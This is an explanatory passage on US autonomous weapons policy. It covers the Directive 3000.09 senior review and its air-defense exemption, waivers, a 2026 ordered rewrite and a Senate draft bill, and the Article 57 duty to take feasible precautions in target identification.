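Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Two of them, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, take part both times. The officials check, among other things, that the targeting logic accounts for risks to non-targets and that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behavior.

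Operator-supervised weapons are exempt from this review if they target materiel (broadly, equipment) and defend a staffed base or a crewed ship or vehicle against "time-critical or saturation attacks". That describes the usual work of Patriot and Aegis, although the directive names neither. Officials must record why a system is exempt, but the public can't easily check their reasoning. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss how the review applied to specific weapons.

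The exemption makes sense for a missile that arrives in 80 seconds. It fits less well if a crew leave automatic mode on against a lone aircraft six minutes away, since that is neither a saturation attack nor obviously time-critical. The exemption also depends on operators being able to step in before the system does unacceptable damage, which is doubtful if the crew set the review time to zero. The directive doesn't discuss whether an aircraft with people aboard counts as materiel. Commanders need senior approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption.

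The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but that power doesn't cover the testing rules. LawAI, a legal research group, lists a provision on these waivers among the notable parts of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. The text in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* adds to federal law a requirement to give notice of the waivers.

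### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The Pentagon last updated the directive in January 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a new version within 90 days. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article from the week of the deadline, says the order also called for preserving the chain of command. Public reporting doesn't make clear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version, so the 2023 requirements may no longer be current.

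A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) warned the defense secretary in a letter that a hasty revision could compress testing and lead to friendly fire. He also said an enemy might provoke such an incident on purpose, to make an ally withdraw American access to its bases. Besides attacks that disguise a missile as an airliner, testers could include ones that use jamming or false signals to make a real airliner look like a missile.

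*Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, welcomes the order, which also requires a review of the directive every year. It argues that prolonged caution has a drawback because Russia is learning from the autonomous systems it already uses in Ukraine. It also calls for the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons. In air defense, that could bring a network such as IBCS under the directive in its own right, even though the launchers are separate. Testing the network as a weapon seems sensible, since one wrong label in it can mislead several batteries.

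The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill on 10 June that would write the existing review process into law and specify criteria for testing. It would also require systems to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and would set up a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The central record could be very useful to testers, who have few other ways to learn about false hostile labels that crews caught in time.

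The same draft relies on DOT&E to check that the weapons work under realistic conditions. The office's staff was cut in 2025, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce its funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. Unless Congress restores the money, the office could take on new duties under the bill with far less money to carry them out.

### The legal duty to take precautions

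The law of war also bears on how carefully a crew must identify a target. Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. For operations at sea or in the air, the article requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

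What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the time available. A call to air traffic control is usually feasible when an aircraft is six minutes away, but not when a missile is 20 seconds from impact. A single rule that allows 20 seconds for both is therefore hard to defend if the system could easily have given the aircraft more time.

Automatic mode also changes when people have to take these precautions, because nobody decides on each shot. The main decision may come hours earlier, when a commander approves the criteria and a crew switch the mode on. Checking the corridor list and testing the rules against harmless flights are arguably part of the duty at that stage. If testers have shown that a rule would cause the system to engage airliners in emergency descents, a commander who uses it unchanged can't easily argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

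In its directive on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, the Pentagon requires a legal review when a service acquires or modifies one, but doesn't say whether a new threshold or doctrine statement counts as a modification. A lawyer who reviewed only the original design would not have seen rules that crews began using later.

Article 57 protects civilians, so it would cover Iran Air 655 but not the Tornado or the F/A-18. Rules of engagement protect friendly aircraft, as does the directive, which defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against anyone or anything that commanders or operators did not intend to target.
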